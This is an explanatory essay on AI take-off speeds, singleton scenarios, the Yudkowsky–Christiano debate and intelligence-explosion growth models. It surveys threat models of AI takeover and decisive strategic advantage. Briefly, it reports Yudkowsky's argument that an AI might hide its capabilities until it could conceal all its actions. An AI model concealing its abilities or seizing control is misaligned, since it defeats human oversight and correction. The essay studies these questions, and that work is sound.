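# Fast take-off and singleton scenarios for advanced AI, and the role of trial and error

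## What do the fast take-off and singleton scenarios claim?

A take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast take-off happens too quickly for society to respond during it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. People discuss the two together because a fast take-off is one possible route to a singleton. If one developer's AI improved enormously within a few months, rivals might not have time to catch up. Critics reply that developers build AI by experiment, release it in stages and correct it after failures, so progress would be slower and more widely shared, and mistakes would be easier to repair.

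### How fast is "fast"?

The idea of runaway growth in machine ability goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

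Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted this in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Researchers now call the problem of meeting this condition alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend.

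Writers now use separate terms for the parts of Good's scenario. Recursive self-improvement means that AI contributes to the research that produces better AI, which then contributes more. Even a coding assistant that saves an AI engineer an hour a day counts. "Intelligence explosion" now means the strong version, where this loop compresses years of progress into months or less. The usual end point is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

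In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted take-offs by how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The length matters because it affects how people can respond. Governments can negotiate treaties and train specialists over decades, but over a few hours they have only the arrangements they made beforehand. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate take-off was more likely than a slow one, reasoning from an equation in which the rate of improvement equals effort divided by difficulty.

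The research group AI Impacts remarked that the criteria for a take-off having happened are generally ambiguous, and later authors have defined them in different ways. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on the economy rather than the machine. By his test, a take-off is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow take-off would be fast by current standards, since a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year and the world economy now grows at around 3%. Past growth also gives reason to expect the slow pattern. AI Impacts found that world output has almost never doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long, and the apparent exceptions fall before 3000 BC.

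The two measures can give different results. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that AI might improve rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys it. That would be a fast take-off by Bostrom's measure, but it would not yet show up in Christiano's.

Other authors measured take-off from a different starting point. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measured it from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Assuming that such AI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave about a 25% chance that this transition takes less than a year and 50% that it takes less than three. For the transition from AI that could do 20% of AI research to AI that could do all of it, the chances fell to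 about 10% and 30%. Davidson's expectations about the world were the same in both cases, so the estimates differ only because the start and end points do.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures take-off from a later point still. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes full automation of coding and superintelligence as milestones. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, gave a median of two years between them in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), with roughly a one-in-five chance of ten years or more. By November 2026, usage had shifted so far that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competing laboratories, took 18 months as its baseline and described 36 months as a slow case, which Bostrom would have called moderate. Recent authors who write "fast" therefore usually mean a few months to a year or two, while earlier authors may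 well mean days.

Even a take-off that lasted a year would be fast compared with the pace of legislation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a self-sustaining acceleration from ordinary AI progress by its speed. It suggests that labour markets may suffer more the faster they have to restructure. Regulators, courts and democratic procedures may lag, and political elites could use a temporary surge in their power to capture institutions. The paper presents these effects as plausible but does not measure them.

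### What counts as a singleton?

In a mailing-list post, Bostrom (1998) was still looking for a good definition of "singleton" but was clear that a singleton need not have one mind and might contain a great many independent ones. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) later defined it as a world order with a single highest-level agency. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

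The term "singleton" is broad. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else is strong enough to thwart. The machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leave people alone, so that they hardly noticed it in daily life. Bostrom also allowed for a singleton with nobody in charge, in which a moral code spreads across the world because its followers favour one another and penalise outsiders. A government of Earth alone would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

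All of these can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, where every party would gain from mutual restraint but none can safely go first. The drawback is that a singleton has no neighbours, so the usual remedies for bad government disappear. When one state among many stagnates, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and better-run societies can serve as models for reform.

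The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called this an open question but thought it more likely true than not. The hypothesis doesn't specify when a singleton will form or require that AI be involved. A federation of states that took eight hundred years to assemble would confirm it, as would a machine that seized control within a year.

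Bostrom's first reason for expecting a singleton was that social organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, which suggests one more step. This trend is weak evidence on its own, because the break-up of the colonial empires in the twentieth century multiplied the number of independent states. His second reason was that technology could make central control easier, through better surveillance, lie detection and communication, and that a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could give one agency a lead that it then uses to stop others catching up. Such a lead is the link to fast take-off. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the same route, using the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world against all opposition. Bostrom also expected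 demand for a singleton to grow if coordination problems worsened, perhaps after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war.

The last consideration in Bostrom's note is that a singleton, once formed, might be permanently stable, because the technologies that helped to create it would also suppress challengers. Since the claim is only that a singleton will form "eventually", even a small yearly chance adds up. If, for illustration, the chance of one forming were one in a thousand each year and singletons never dissolved, the probability that one exists after a thousand years would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. This assumes that the yearly chance holds steady, which it might not. Bostrom noted that wider use of cryptography could make centralised control harder, and that settlement of distant space could put some people permanently beyond any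 one agency's reach.

### Speed, continuity and concentration

A singleton could form without any take-off, and a fast take-off might not produce one. But people debating these scenarios tend to conflate three questions: how fast AI improves, how continuously it improves, and how concentrated the resulting power becomes.

Speed and continuity are the easiest to confuse. A discontinuity is a jump in capability well above the earlier trend, and a take-off can be fast without one. Davidson put about 15% on a take-off of less than a year even if progress is entirely continuous, because AI may already be improving very quickly by the time it can do a fifth of cognitive work, and the remaining distance may be short. Speed is also separate from concentration, since several developers could go through a fast take-off side by side and reach a multipolar outcome, in which several actors with advanced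 AI keep each other in check.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell a story that is fast, continuous and concentrated. As Lifland, one of the co-authors, retold it on AXRP, AI comes close to automating all coding early in 2027, each improvement speeds up work on the next, and superintelligence exists by that December. In the ending the authors thought likelier, the United States and China then agree to hand power to a merged AI that is supposed to serve both countries, unaware that neither side's AI shares human aims. The singleton in this story is the product of a treaty. Lifland granted that the merged system might in practice behave like two AIs cooperating. (The authors chose 2027 as the single most likely year when they published; their median dates were later.)

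If AI progress is discontinuous, the result is the scenario that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls "FOOM". Sarma and colleagues summarise it as one project's capabilities rapidly outpacing the rest of the world's. In this scenario, earlier and weaker AI need not have transformed the economy first, so an observer watching growth statistics could see nothing unusual until it was too late to act.

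*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a slow, continuous and multipolar scenario. Governments delay superintelligence until 2040, developers make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) presented the scenario as a recommendation and not a prediction. In its timeline, superintelligence would have come in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened. The two countries slow the pace by banning rapid intelligence explosions, and their agreement holds partly because each can destroy the other's newer computing hardware if the agreement breaks down (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*).

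The speed of a take-off is therefore partly a political choice, but technical limits may also constrain it. Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" position. Its holders think superintelligence could come a decade or more after AI that fully automates research, because new ideas get harder to find or hardware and data run short.

### How developers build an AI system, and what trial and error does

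That position depends on the practical details of AI development. Researchers have many more ideas than they have compute, meaning the hardware and computing time needed to train, test and run AI. So they first try a new network design or a different mix of training data on models much smaller than the one they intend to build, and they discard most of what they try. Scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the compute and data used to train it, help them estimate from these small models how a large one will behave.

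The large training run comes next and can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. The model learns to predict text and other data by adjusting after each error. Further training uses human demonstrations, ratings of the model's answers, and tasks such as programming where a computer can check the result. This turns the model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. The developer tests the model for ability, dangerous skills and misbehaviour, and its staff start using it, often for research towards the next model. Recursive self-improvement would begin at this stage, before public release. The developer usually releases the model in stages, first to selected outsiders and then more widely. When users run into failures that the tests missed, the developer adds safeguards, retrains the model or withdraws it.

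Trial and error enters the debate in two roles. The first is as a limit on the speed of research, because even a very clever AI researcher must wait for experiments to finish. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models an agent that searches for productive actions. Where the remaining problems are easy, even an agent acting at random solves them quickly, and intelligence speeds up the work by a factor of only 1.8. Intelligence brings a large advantage only where there are many possible answers and most are wrong, and there the agent has to run many tests. This objection is aimed at scenarios that need new physical technology. It applies less to research into AI software, where a test needs chips and time but no laboratory or factory. *AI 2027* puts the software stage first, with an explosion in AI research in 2027 and a build-up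 of robots and factories over the next two years.

Trial and error is also a way to learn how to make AI safe. In iterative deployment, developers release AI systems in stages and use what they learn from each to make the next one safer. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that catalogues arguments about AI risk, records the view that iterative development builds safety controls, and the related claim that society will have time to observe, debate and respond if there is no fast take-off. People who already expect gradual development can reasonably count on learning as they go, but they cannot use that learning as a reason to expect development to be gradual.

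Experiments could slow a take-off only a little and still teach developers a lot, or the reverse. The slower the take-off, the more rounds of learning developers get. If one generation of AI takes three months to train, test and correct, a three-year take-off allows twelve rounds and a one-year take-off allows four. Those rounds help only while mistakes remain reversible, which may stop being true on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI that could seize control. *AI 2027* has a second, happier ending, in which the leading company slows down for a few months and its alignment work happens to succeed. Lifland said on AXRP that the team also tried to write a version that did not depend on two or three months being enough, but had trouble writing one that seemed realistic.

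## Would advanced AI arrive in a jump or in visible steps?

A few extra months for alignment work help only if someone knows when to use them. People would get a warning and something to practise on if advanced AI builds up through weaker versions that already do remarkable things, but they may get neither if it arrives in a jump. Researchers have argued over which to expect since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on a blog read by thousands.

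### One project or many

Hanson expected AI to change the world roughly as farming and industry had. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with mechanical gears, which led to the steam engine, which led to the railway. Many people and firms contributed over decades, and industrialisation didn't happen on any particular day. If AI develops like that, no single project gets far ahead, because each relies on others for most of what it needs.

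Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights in one project might be enough for a jump. The whole process could take from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reprints his two main reasons. First, he expected that when an AI improves the methods by which it improves itself, progress would either die out or accelerate rapidly, because steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. His second reason came from the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, which suggested to him that general intelligence might have a threshold, and that a machine could become far more powerful once "the last gear is added".

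Hanson expected the first human-like AIs to be computer copies of individual human brains, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying. His view that AI would arrive gradually didn't depend on this prediction, and in 2018 Paul Christiano restated it for machine learning.

Christiano's central claim was that someone will have very powerful AI before anyone has incredibly powerful AI. A company that can build a machine this year could usually have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing machine would still change the world a good deal. He expected AI that makes the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year to come before AI that makes it grow by 100% a year, probably with years between them. His test is therefore whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

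Christiano agreed that progress would probably be explosive by the time AI reached human level, and said the dispute was about what happens before then. A gradual take-off even brings human-level AI sooner, other things being equal, because weaker AI speeds up the research that leads to it. He also saw about a 30% chance that take-off would fail his own test for being gradual.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021, granting that historians can always find a precursor to a technology but denying that its effects must be proportional to how close it came to the finished version. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, it was almost critical but of little use as a source of power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Similarly, a machine with 95% of the ideas needed for advanced AI might have far less than 10%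 of the impact.

Yudkowsky also expected economic growth to stay at ordinary rates until the world ended, with neither of Christiano's doublings beforehand. One reason was that regulation can keep useful inventions off the market for years. By his account, researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait was bureaucratic. The other reason was that an AI might hide what it can do. If it could conceal only 95% of its actions, it would have reason to hold back until it was sure of concealing all of them.

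An AI's ability could rise smoothly while its effects arrive all at once. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200 at the same growth rate, the AI transforms society.

### Chimps, guns and bombs

Yudkowsky and Christiano repeatedly discussed chimpanzees. The steps from rhesus monkey to chimp and from chimp to human each multiplied the number of neurons by about four, yet only the second produced mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answered that chimps were hardly selected for making technology or accumulating culture, so easy improvements in those skills could go unused for a very long time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company with brilliant products and no sales department. Sales shoot up when the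 company creates one, but only because the managers had overlooked something obvious. AI companies search hard for anything that makes their products more useful, so they should leave fewer such gaps.

Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that humans didn't evolve to build nuclear plants either, yet the brain that chipped flint handaxes turned out to be general enough to do it. His example shows that designs with very broad abilities exist, but not that AI developers will find one suddenly. It is also weak evidence because it is a single case, and evolution selected for very different things than AI developers do.

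Most other cases in the history of technology favour Christiano. Early guns were worse than crossbows. The fifteenth-century arquebus did more damage and was easier to use, but it was slower and much less accurate, and muskets and rifles improved on it gradually. Powered flight came more suddenly, because so few people were working on it that a small team could make several breakthroughs in quick succession, and because there is little middle ground between flying and failing to fly. Nuclear weapons were sudden for a more fundamental reason, since a chain reaction needs all of its conditions at once. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a broad survey by AI Impacts also found that jumps usually occur where physical facts imply them, for instance when people switch to a new means of travel or communication.

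AI is no longer a neglected field, so the Wright brothers are a poor comparison, though this depends on how broadly one defines a field. Hardly anyone worked on heavier-than-air flight in 1903, but many people worked on flight if balloons and airships count. Similarly, a small group could find a new method within the crowded field of AI. Christiano replied that a new method in a big field usually starts out worse than the old one and attracts money and attention well before overtaking it, as he thought had happened with solar power and deep learning.

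The comparison with the bomb only works if there is a threshold, and the obvious candidate is self-improvement. If AI went abruptly from being useless at AI research to being good at it, progress would jump. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come first, and he was right about this. AI systems already do part of the research at the leading companies, and the evaluation group METR has found that progress at one of them has roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Quickly, There's No Time* that recursive self-improvement has no exact starting time, but he still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has begun in earnest.

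### Gradual progress can still be very fast

Davidson's 2023 model showed with numbers that gradual progress is less reassuring than it seems. It measures every AI system by effective compute, which is the compute used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The largest systems of 2022 were at about 10^24 operations, and an earlier estimate had put AI that could do every job at around 10^35. Davidson estimated that such a system would most likely need around ten thousand times as much effective compute as one that could do only 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value. This estimate was very uncertain, ranging from ten times to a billion times as much.

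At the model's early growth rate of roughly tenfold a year, a ten-thousandfold increase takes four years. But the growth rate rises, because capable AI attracts investment and does some of the research. Davidson's central estimate was about three years to go from 20% of jobs to all of them.

Superintelligence would follow within another one to twelve months. Davidson explains why with a rough calculation. If 20,000 researchers take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, that doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If the next doubling is a hundred times harder by the time human-level AI exists, it would take 4 million. But a tenth of the compute used to train such an AI could run about 100 million copies of it. If each copy did the work of one person, they would finish in a few weeks. This calculation leaves out the wait for training runs and new chips, which the full model partly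 accounts for. If those bottlenecks are severe enough, the model no longer produces an explosion.

Capability never jumps in this model. The only abrupt change is in spending, on an assumed date when investors recognize AI's importance. Davidson guessed 2034 for that date, which was far too late, and the model's date of 2043 for human-level AI was probably too late as well. Whatever the dates, a three-year take-off is shorter than many parliamentary terms, so the same government could be in office for both the first clear warning and the end of the take-off.

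### Could a new kind of AI skip the steps?

Davidson's scale is based on the assumption that more effective compute makes AI more capable, as it has for large language models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots and agents. Byrnes (2025) rejects that assumption in *Foom & Doom 1* and expects that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different, more brain-like kind of AI will reach it suddenly.

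The argument starts from the human cortex, which Byrnes regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. The design for the whole brain has to fit into a rather small genome, and humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so at least one extremely powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

Byrnes guesses that once a system of this kind does anything that looks impressive, getting from there to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. Ten people could do that much research in three years or less. In *AI 2027*, the same gap takes millions of person-years.

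The estimate is so low because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models imitate human writing, which gives them a quick start but makes it unclear how they could go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it well past that level takes very little more. By the time the new AI could do useful intellectual work, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems.

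Byrnes also expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks and to need no more hardware than one gaming graphics card. Going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would then take between zero and two years, and recursive self-improvement would hardly matter. Bostrom treats the speed of take-off as effort divided by difficulty. Byrnes expects a fast take-off because the difficulty is low, whereas most authors expect one because the effort is enormous. The developers might still be testing the system when it became superintelligent, so nobody would have deployed a weaker version that could serve as a warning.

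A gradualist can object that an AI would pass human level slowly, because its natural advantages, such as speed and the ability to copy itself, would make up for its weaknesses early on. Byrnes replies that a slow transition would need a bottleneck that takes years to remove but still lets the system do impressive work, and he can't think of one. That is a fair challenge, but failing to think of a bottleneck is weak evidence that none exists, since people who build complicated things often run into ones they didn't expect.

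Another objection is that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes replied with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that had remained open despite a million-dollar prize. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. The example still supports his point that a problem can go unsolved for a long time and then be solved. But the AI proof fits less well with his claim that language models will remain ordinary research aids, in the same class as a code editor.

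Byrnes offers the figure of 0 to 30 person-years as a guess. It matters mostly if language models stall, because if they reach superintelligence first, a brain-like method would arrive in a world they had already transformed. Byrnes puts human-level AI of the new kind "probably 5–25 years" away, which leaves plenty of time for language models to reach superintelligence first.

### What the test scores show

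Scores on individual tests do jump. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

A leap like this can come from steady improvement. If a puzzle takes ten steps and all of them have to be right, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves 0.6% of such puzzles (0.6^10). At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 96.5% it solves 70%. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't work exactly like this, but scores on many tests of long tasks follow a similar pattern, staying near zero for a long time and then climbing steeply. The climb is real, because if a dangerous task also has ten steps, the chance of completing it rises just as sharply. This is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind with the nuclear pile.

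Broad indices combine many tests and tend to move more smoothly, because scores on different tests rise steeply at different times. They also show how close the leading companies are. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI and trails it by three points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If one project had found Yudkowsky's last gear and released the result, it should stand out from its rivals on these indices. So far none does, though the companies' unreleased models might look different.

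Past forecasts offer another check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found nearly all of them too slow, including his own extrapolation of the trend to the end of 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Progress has therefore been faster than the old trend but slower than a forecast that assumed rapid acceleration, so it seems to be speeding up without a sudden jump.

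Progress on real work may be slower than either kind of score suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that benchmarks suggest AI can complete with what OpenAI and Google report from their own operations. It finds the benchmark-based figure 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, at a success rate of 80%. So test scores can jump while what people get done changes only modestly.

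All of this evidence concerns the kind of AI that companies are now building. It makes a jump from language models less likely, but it has almost no bearing on Byrnes's scenario, which depends on a method that nobody has yet made to work and that therefore doesn't appear on any index.

### Has Christiano given up on gradual progress?

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, the best-known gradualist, began to sound like his old opponents. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers press on at full speed. A week earlier he had opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by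 calling the risk within three years high. Wells's *Driverless* (2026) reports that he described it as "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

Mathematics did much to change Christiano's mind. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he cited hundreds of results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, along with METR's finding. In his second lecture, covered in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026), he argued that AI had driven more advances in mathematics during October than there had been in the previous decade. He then asked what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. He granted that it is messier than mathematics and depends more on compute, but it also gets far more money and attention.

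A surge of that kind is hard to call gradual, and Christiano told Patel there was "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth. But he has always accepted the cause he names, which is that progress speeds up as AI takes over more and more of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano's odds aren't unusual now. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gave about 20% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

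Christiano has kept his account of how AI improves but moved its dates earlier. His expectations about the economy have held up less well. If superintelligence came within a year, world output would not have time to double over four years first. His forecast could still pass his own test, because the first one-year doubling might come much later. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think the explosion in capabilities is already under way, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline, and at that rate output would take about 14 to 18 years to double. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI hold a similar combination of views, expecting human-level AI soon and a slow transformation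 of the physical world after it.

In 2018, Christiano described a period of years in which very powerful AI would visibly speed up the whole economy before anything more dangerous existed. AI now solves famous mathematical problems, but the world economy is still growing at about its usual 3% a year. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer on that point, and growth figures are not a reliable warning of dangerous AI.

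## Could AI that does AI research set off runaway progress?

Christiano expects AI progress to accelerate because AI is taking over AI research. Progress runs away only if the AI researchers improve faster than the research problems get harder. Every improvement gives a developer better AI researchers, or more of them, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, and the next may take more work to find.

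### From Bostrom's ratio to a growth equation

Bostrom described this balance as a ratio of effort to difficulty. He called the effort "optimisation power", the design work that goes into improving AI, weighted by its quality. The difficulty is "recalcitrance", the amount of that work needed to raise intelligence by one unit.

Once an AI does its own design work, optimisation power depends on how intelligent it is. Suppose that doubling its intelligence doubles its optimisation power. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though possibly at quite a low rate. Bostrom got an explosion by supposing that recalcitrance also halves whenever intelligence doubles. According to the philosopher David Thorstad, intelligence would then double in 7.5 months, reach a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approach infinity at 18 months (Thorstad (2024), in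 *Against the singularity hypothesis*).

Recent authors mostly use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technological progress in general. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

A′ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, for instance how much work it does per unit of compute, and A′ is how fast that level rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year, but if it is above zero, that percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

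When AI does all the research, L depends on A. A developer with a fixed amount of compute, C, can run twice as many AI researchers once the software is twice as efficient, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

A′ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing. Bostrom's explosive case corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, and his exponential case to λ = β = 1.

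If λ−β is 0.5 and the first doubling of the software takes six months, each later doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, because 2^(−0.5) is about 0.71. Infinitely many doublings would then take only about 20.5 months in total. If λ−β is −0.25, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the one before, and the total time grows without limit.

| | λ−β = 0.5 | λ−β = 0 | λ−β = −0.25 |
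|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 4.2 months | 6 months | 7.1 months |
| Third doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 8.5 months |
| Fourth doubling | 2.1 months | 6 months | 10.1 months |
| First ten doublings together | 20 months | 5 years | 12 years |

No real software becomes infinitely good, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to. He takes the infinity as a sign that the equation must stop fitting at some earlier date. The software might approach the best that its hardware allows, or each round of improvement might take some minimum time. But the first column reaches ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, before the infinity becomes a problem.

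Authors usually sum up the balance between λ and β in one number, r, the returns to research effort, but they define it in two ways. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use r for λ/β, while Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values can differ widely. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.25, r is 3 by the first definition and 1.5 by the second. From here on, r means λ/β.

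### How large is r?

r is the number of times AI software doubles when the total research that has gone into it doubles. The research group Forethought illustrates this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with AIs that write papers. At first, one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so that two AIs fit on the same hardware. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, which is the same as r being above 1.

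Researchers can estimate r before AI research is fully automated, because human researchers face the same supply of ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares two growth rates. AI has been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year, and research staff at the leading laboratories have been growing about 2.4-fold. In logarithms these are rates of 0.92 and 0.86 a year, and their ratio gives an r of 1.07. That is only slightly above 1, and r would be 0.81 if efficiency had only doubled each year.

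Chan and colleagues rely on higher values, between 1.2 and 1.9, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated for three areas of AI research. The highest value is for language models, and it is the only one whose 90% range (1.07 to 3.21) lies entirely above 1. Forethought lists central estimates for other kinds of software, including 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning and scheduling) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

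Most of these numbers are above 1, but they are less independent than they look. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model measured take-off in effective compute, co-wrote Forethought's studies and is also one of Chan's co-authors. The estimates also rely repeatedly on the same few data sets, especially one on image recognition. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort crudely, by counting the people who have published papers in a field. If important ideas came from neighbouring fields that grew at a different rate, the estimate is off. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate's data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise.

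A more serious problem is that computing power grew throughout the period. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps a lot in large training runs but little in small ones. Some of the progress that these estimates credit to researchers may therefore have depended on bigger computers. In a study that is one of Tadepalli's sources, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold did not depend on the scale of training. If only the gains that don't depend on scale continued on fixed hardware, r would be about 0.1, and progress would fizzle out almost at once. This is probably too pessimistic, because developers already own enormous computers and could keep finding methods that help at that scale. But nobody has measured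 how many such methods are left.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) tries to correct for these problems one at a time. It starts with the estimate for image recognition, an r of 1.4. It doubles this to 2.8 because better training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies. Improvements after the main training run raise r to about 4. The paper then lowers r to 3 because compute for experiments is fixed, to 1.7 because hardware stops growing, and to 1.2 because researchers will have used up easy ideas by 2030. The result is close to the starting estimate only because large upward and downward corrections nearly cancel. Most of these corrections are judgement calls, so Forethought uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

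### Tenfold faster in a year and a half

Chan's 21 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They argue that AI expands its developer's research workforce, which then builds better AI that expands the workforce again.

The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a human expert will need no more computing power to run than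 today's AI, which may not be true of the first such systems.

For the second step, Chan and colleagues average the estimates from the three research areas, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. The growth rate is ten times as high after about eight and a half doublings, which take about 17 months in total. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

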